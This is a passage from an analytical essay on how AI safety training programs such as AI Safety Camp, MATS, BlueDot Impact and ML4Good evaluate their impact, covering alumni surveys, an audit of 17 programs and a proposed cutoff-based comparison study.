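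The Manifund page for that campaign still showed no donations in late January 2026, with 41 days to go. In a later version of the appeal, AI Safety Camp said that up to $50,000 of the matching money remained, which suggests that donors had used about $60,000 by then. The final total is unclear, but the camp is recruiting again, so the next edition seems to be going ahead.

### Did the evaluation move any donor?

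Nobody who gave a public reason for donating mentioned Arb. Bushnaq, one of Arb's best examples, gave €5,000 before the organizers published the preliminary result, saying that without the sixth camp he might never have become an AI safety researcher. He gave again in 2025 because of the camp's record. That year a donor named Jason cited the alumni's comments and the organizers' argument for their past impact. Leong, the former project lead, also gave that year, to acknowledge what he had got out of the camp. Erik Leklem, who gave in 2026, was taking part in a project at the time and wanted to support work on slowing down AI.

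Most donors give no public reason for donating, and some may have read the evaluation without mentioning it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which contributed the most, is the hardest to judge because its reasons for offering the match are unclear. For the tenth camp, one of the fund's evaluators claimed to be "a big believer in this project", but the fund attributed the lack of a main grant to about 100 competing projects and tighter funding.

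Habryka is the only institutional grantmaker who publicly discussed both the camp and Arb's work, and he was not persuaded. He had recommended against a grant before the results came out.

The organizers soon stopped using the result, and neither their 2025 nor their 2026 appeal includes the $12,000 to $30,000 figure. Both prominently feature a recommendation from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the camp the gold standard "by all accounts" and said he would start there if he were going to fund a program of this type. His recommendation describes the camp's reputation, and is probably easier for a donor to act on than a conversion rate.

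Linsefors said in 2024 that Arb would publish a second report. She had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much the camp had contributed to their success. Those interviews would have partly answered the critic who cared about the few best researchers. The second report does not seem to have been published.

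## What do MATS's reports show, and what would a comparison group add?

MATS has published no outside evaluation like the one Arb did for AI Safety Camp. Most public information about its results comes from its own staff, who review individual cohorts and surveyed alumni in 2024.

### The winter 2023-24 cohort

MATS's retrospective on its fifth program covers 63 participants, chosen from 429 applicants. It gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. On average, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.2 out of 10, and mentors rated theirs at 8.2. Participants rated their mentorship 8.1.

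Mentors also assessed what 56 participants could achieve. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16% could found a new safety organization. A later follow-up provides an early check on the job-offer estimate. Thirty-six participants stayed on for a four-month extension in spring 2024, and MATS followed up with 18 of them about five months after it ended. Most participants in the extension had hoped to join a leading AI lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Eleven of the 18 worked full-time on AI safety, and three were unemployed. The mentors may still have been right about people's ability, since MATS attributed part of the problem to a shortage of jobs.

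At the start of the winter program, MATS asked participants what they would be doing if it didn't exist. Twenty-four percent said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said the same with a mentor, so up to 37% expected to do alignment research that winter anyway. Another 21% said they would be working at a tech company outside the field. These answers are unusually useful because MATS collected them before the program could influence them, though they cover only that winter and not the rest of participants' careers.

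A survey of alumni led MATS to lower its stipend. Participants in summer 2023 had received $40 an hour, and MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $13.50, and 35% would have come without a stipend. MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends, cut the rate to $30, which made room for about 18 more participants. MATS acknowledged that the survey had limitations, since alumni already knew how valuable the program had been to them, and people who found the stipend too low would not have become alumni. It had heard of one person who didn't apply for this reason. From January 2027, the stipend MATS offers works out at $40 an hour again.

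MATS also planned a better balance of research subjects, since just over half of the final presentations were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It wanted to give mentors in AI governance more support. An advisory board would help choose mentors, and more applicants would take a programming test before mentors reviewed them. The change in subjects seems to have lasted, since MATS advertised its summer 2026 program as covering security and governance too.

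### The 2024 alumni survey

In September 2024 MATS reported on a survey of alumni from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. The survey received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 78% (about 56 people) were doing alignment research, 35 of them in a job or internship and 21 independently. Independent work can be precarious. One respondent, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, found living on short-term grants too stressful.

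The survey contains no information about the other 85 alumni. If none of them did alignment research, the share for the whole group was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%:

$$\frac{56}{157} \approx 36\% \qquad \frac{56+85}{157} \approx 90\%$$

If half of them did, it was about 63%. Counting only jobs and internships, the minimum is 22%.

MATS also reported that "for 78% of respondents" their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published any alignment research, so the figure presumably means about 38 of those 49. MATS did not say how many chose "probably" rather than the weaker "possibly". Some respondents may also have found the options confusing. One, asked about two conferences they had organized, answered that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them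 up by less than six months and by more than six months.

MATS asked alumni whether the program had made any outcomes worse, and published some of their criticism. One former machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another respondent said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken a lot of time away from research. A third called the experience slightly negative overall, because it had left them feeling out of place in AI safety and less interested in it. People who feel this way are probably less likely to answer an alumni survey, so such experiences may be more common among all alumni than among those who responded.

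The report originally said that 7% of respondents, or five people, worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). MATS later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Two of the five had not completed any of the first four programs, and another two had replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Adding those two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because it left out several other late replies. The correction seems fair, though a percentage based on one person means little. The category is also vague. According to the job descriptions MATS published, two of the remaining three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment, and the third was at a startup incubator working on "AI safety-boosting startups".

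In a forum comment whose date is unclear, MATS reported eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. Among the survey's respondents, the ratio was 35 to one. The two figures may cover different cohorts or use different definitions, but alumni who went into capabilities may also have been less willing to reply to the survey.

### Where does the 80% come from?

While raising money for the 2026 programs, Kidd told donors that 80% of alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety and that 10% had founded safety organizations or teams. MATS repeated the 80% figure in its call for summer 2026 but left out the cutoff date, which matters because recent graduates have had less time to find work.

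MATS has not explained how it got these figures. In a comment on the 2024 survey, it said it was researching where each alumnus worked, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public, and promised to share the results separately. If the newer percentages come from this research, they should be much more reliable than a survey that fewer than half of alumni answered. But readers can't check how many people MATS found or what it counted as AI safety. The newer category also includes security and is probably broader than alignment research, so the 78% from 2024 isn't part of the same series. The fall from 80% to the latest 75% may be real.

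Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, which does not seem to have come out yet. MATS's September job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), described the organization's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst was due to start by December 1 and will be expected to estimate counterfactual impact instead of just counting outcomes.

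### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited what 17 programs, including MATS and AI Safety Camp, had published about their impact, and posted the results on the EA Forum. The auditor was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. They used AI for the initial search and checked each figure against the original page.

| What the programs publish | Number out of 17 |
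|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

The auditor cited MATS's 46% response rate correctly and called MATS one of the most transparent programs in the audit. Programs tended to put their most impressive figures in recruitment posts and donation appeals, where they explained them least. MATS did this too. It gave a response rate in its alumni report but didn't explain how it arrived at the 80% figure it advertised to donors and applicants.

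The audit is less reliable on some individual programs. The auditor wrote that AI Safety Camp had never received a grant from a major funder, but the Future Fund had given it one. The auditor also criticized BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, for claiming that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months without giving a definition, total or method. That criticism is fair, but BlueDot has published a more careful account of an earlier course.

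BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates, or 37% of the cohort, were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 participants at the start. BlueDot compared people's answers in 2024 with the career plans they had given in 2022, and estimated that only 20 of the 123, about 6% of the cohort, would not have been in the field without the course. It believed it had helped another 85 to have more impact sooner. BlueDot did not use a comparison group, so the auditor's count remains zero, but its own estimates show how much a placement rate can differ from counterfactual impact.

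The auditor was most struck by a different figure, the 30% of respondents to MATS's 2024 survey who would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field without MATS, in which case its results would partly reflect whom it selects rather than what it does for them. This is plausible, but willingness to work unpaid for a few months is weak evidence for it. When MATS followed up with some alumni who had given low figures in its earlier stipend survey, they mentioned savings, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food.

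### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity study, which researchers in other fields have used to evaluate early-career grants and a startup accelerator. Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Applicants with 79 and 81 are probably about equally able, but only those with 81 take part. Researchers plot the share of applicants who later work in AI safety against their scores. If the share rises gradually but jumps at 80, the size of the jump is an estimate of the program's effect on people near the cutoff.

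The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find both in public sources without a survey. The auditor noted that programs collected applicants' scores for admissions and would need the applicants' consent, or a documented legal justification, to use them for research.

The method works only if small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in ability. To support this assumption, the auditor cited one senior researcher's earlier and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. Individual ratings often changed by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two who eventually did best had first been rated "below average".

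MATS mentors choose their own participants, so the program has no single cutoff. In winter 2023-24, mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants, so a study would need each mentor's ranking. That winter might also provide an unusually good comparison group, because MATS didn't have enough money to admit everyone its mentors wanted. It described the applicants it narrowly rejected as "generally quite talented". If MATS still has the records, it could look up what happened to the people whom a mentor wanted but it couldn't fund.

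A bigger problem is the number of people. Suppose 75% of 60 participants and 60% of 60 narrowly rejected applicants end up in AI safety. The margin of error on the 15-point gap, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{60} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{60}} \approx 0.17$$

or 17 points, so the program might have had no effect at all. With 300 people in each group the margin falls to about 7 points. A regression discontinuity study needs even more people, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score. The auditor therefore suggested combining data from several programs, which would make it harder to judge any one of them.

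A reliable measure of the gap between fellows and a comparison group would let funders estimate the cost of each additional researcher. According to Kidd, each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. If the program raises the share of fellows working in AI safety by 15 percentage points, each additional researcher costs $272,000, and if it raises the share by 40 points, $102,000. Nobody has published the actual increase, so MATS could be expensive or quite reasonable. Neither cost estimate includes the value of making people better researchers or getting them into the field sooner.

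### Why Kidd was not convinced

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and isn't aiming only for jobs they would otherwise have missed. He pointed to the 2024 survey, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Speed is a reasonable goal, especially if, as Kidd expects, AI will match human abilities within a few years, but measuring MATS's effect on it still requires a comparison group. The auditor answered that researchers could compare how long participants and rejected applicants took to get their first job in the field.

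Kidd also thinks that without programs like MATS, junior researchers would get funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organizations would still struggle to grow. Following up with rejected applicants who didn't join another program would test his prediction about junior researchers.

Another commenter, drawing on experience in global health, wanted MATS to go further and choose randomly among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who decide whom to work with, and that the best ones accept only the strongest applicants. Kidd added that a slightly worse cohort could waste mentors' time, and that the most important results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. MATS's data support part of this argument, since 74% of the mentors who answered a survey in winter 2023-24 said that mentoring took time from projects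 they were already pursuing.

These are serious objections to randomizing, but they don't apply to the auditor's proposed study of past applicants, which wouldn't change who got in or take any of the mentors' time. Kidd didn't reject such a study, and suggested something similar, a database of everyone in AI safety that might show whether MATS had made a difference to their careers. The global health commenter pointed out that a program could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was good. The auditor recommended publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis in advance, and having someone record outcomes without knowing who had taken part.

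Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never published the analyses. He thought they might be better than an independent study, because few evaluators outside the grantmaker have the expertise to judge AI safety research. Critics replied that a grantmaker looks for the best available grants, which is different from measuring what one program changed, and that nobody can check or learn from an unpublished analysis. Kidd then clarified that he would prefer an independent analysis if a capable team did it. He would even fund an AI safety counterpart to the charity evaluator GiveWell, he said, if this weren't an obvious conflict of interest.

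The unpublished investigations may well have given Coefficient Giving good reasons to fund MATS, but they are of little use to anyone else because it is unclear what the results were or whether there was a comparison group.

A commenter who had worked on admissions for ML4Good, another training program, raised a different objection, that a cutoff study would never compare the best participants with similar applicants who had been turned away. The commenter expected the best three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and thought the program existed mostly for those three. MATS also believes that most of its impact comes from its most promising applicants.

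The auditor answered, in a separate exchange, that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a program, so its effect might be largest near the cutoff. That may be true of jobs but is less convincing for new organizations. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, and founding one such organization could outweigh many ordinary placements. Detailed interviews would probably reveal more about such cases than a cutoff study. The auditor agreed that the study would mainly help funders decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, and would be less useful for deciding whether a program should exist.

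A comparison group would not show whether someone equally good would otherwise have taken an alumnus's job. The auditor cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If good applicants are plentiful, a program may change who gets a job without adding much to the field. The auditor suggested asking employers who hire from a program who else they had considered and what they would have done without that person.

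Soon after the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had already done for a funding application, and said the audit had prompted it to do so. The organization advertised free eight-day bootcamps for summer 2026 (ML4Good, 2026). It had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, reported the response rate and full cost per outcome, and tried to estimate results for people who didn't reply. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.
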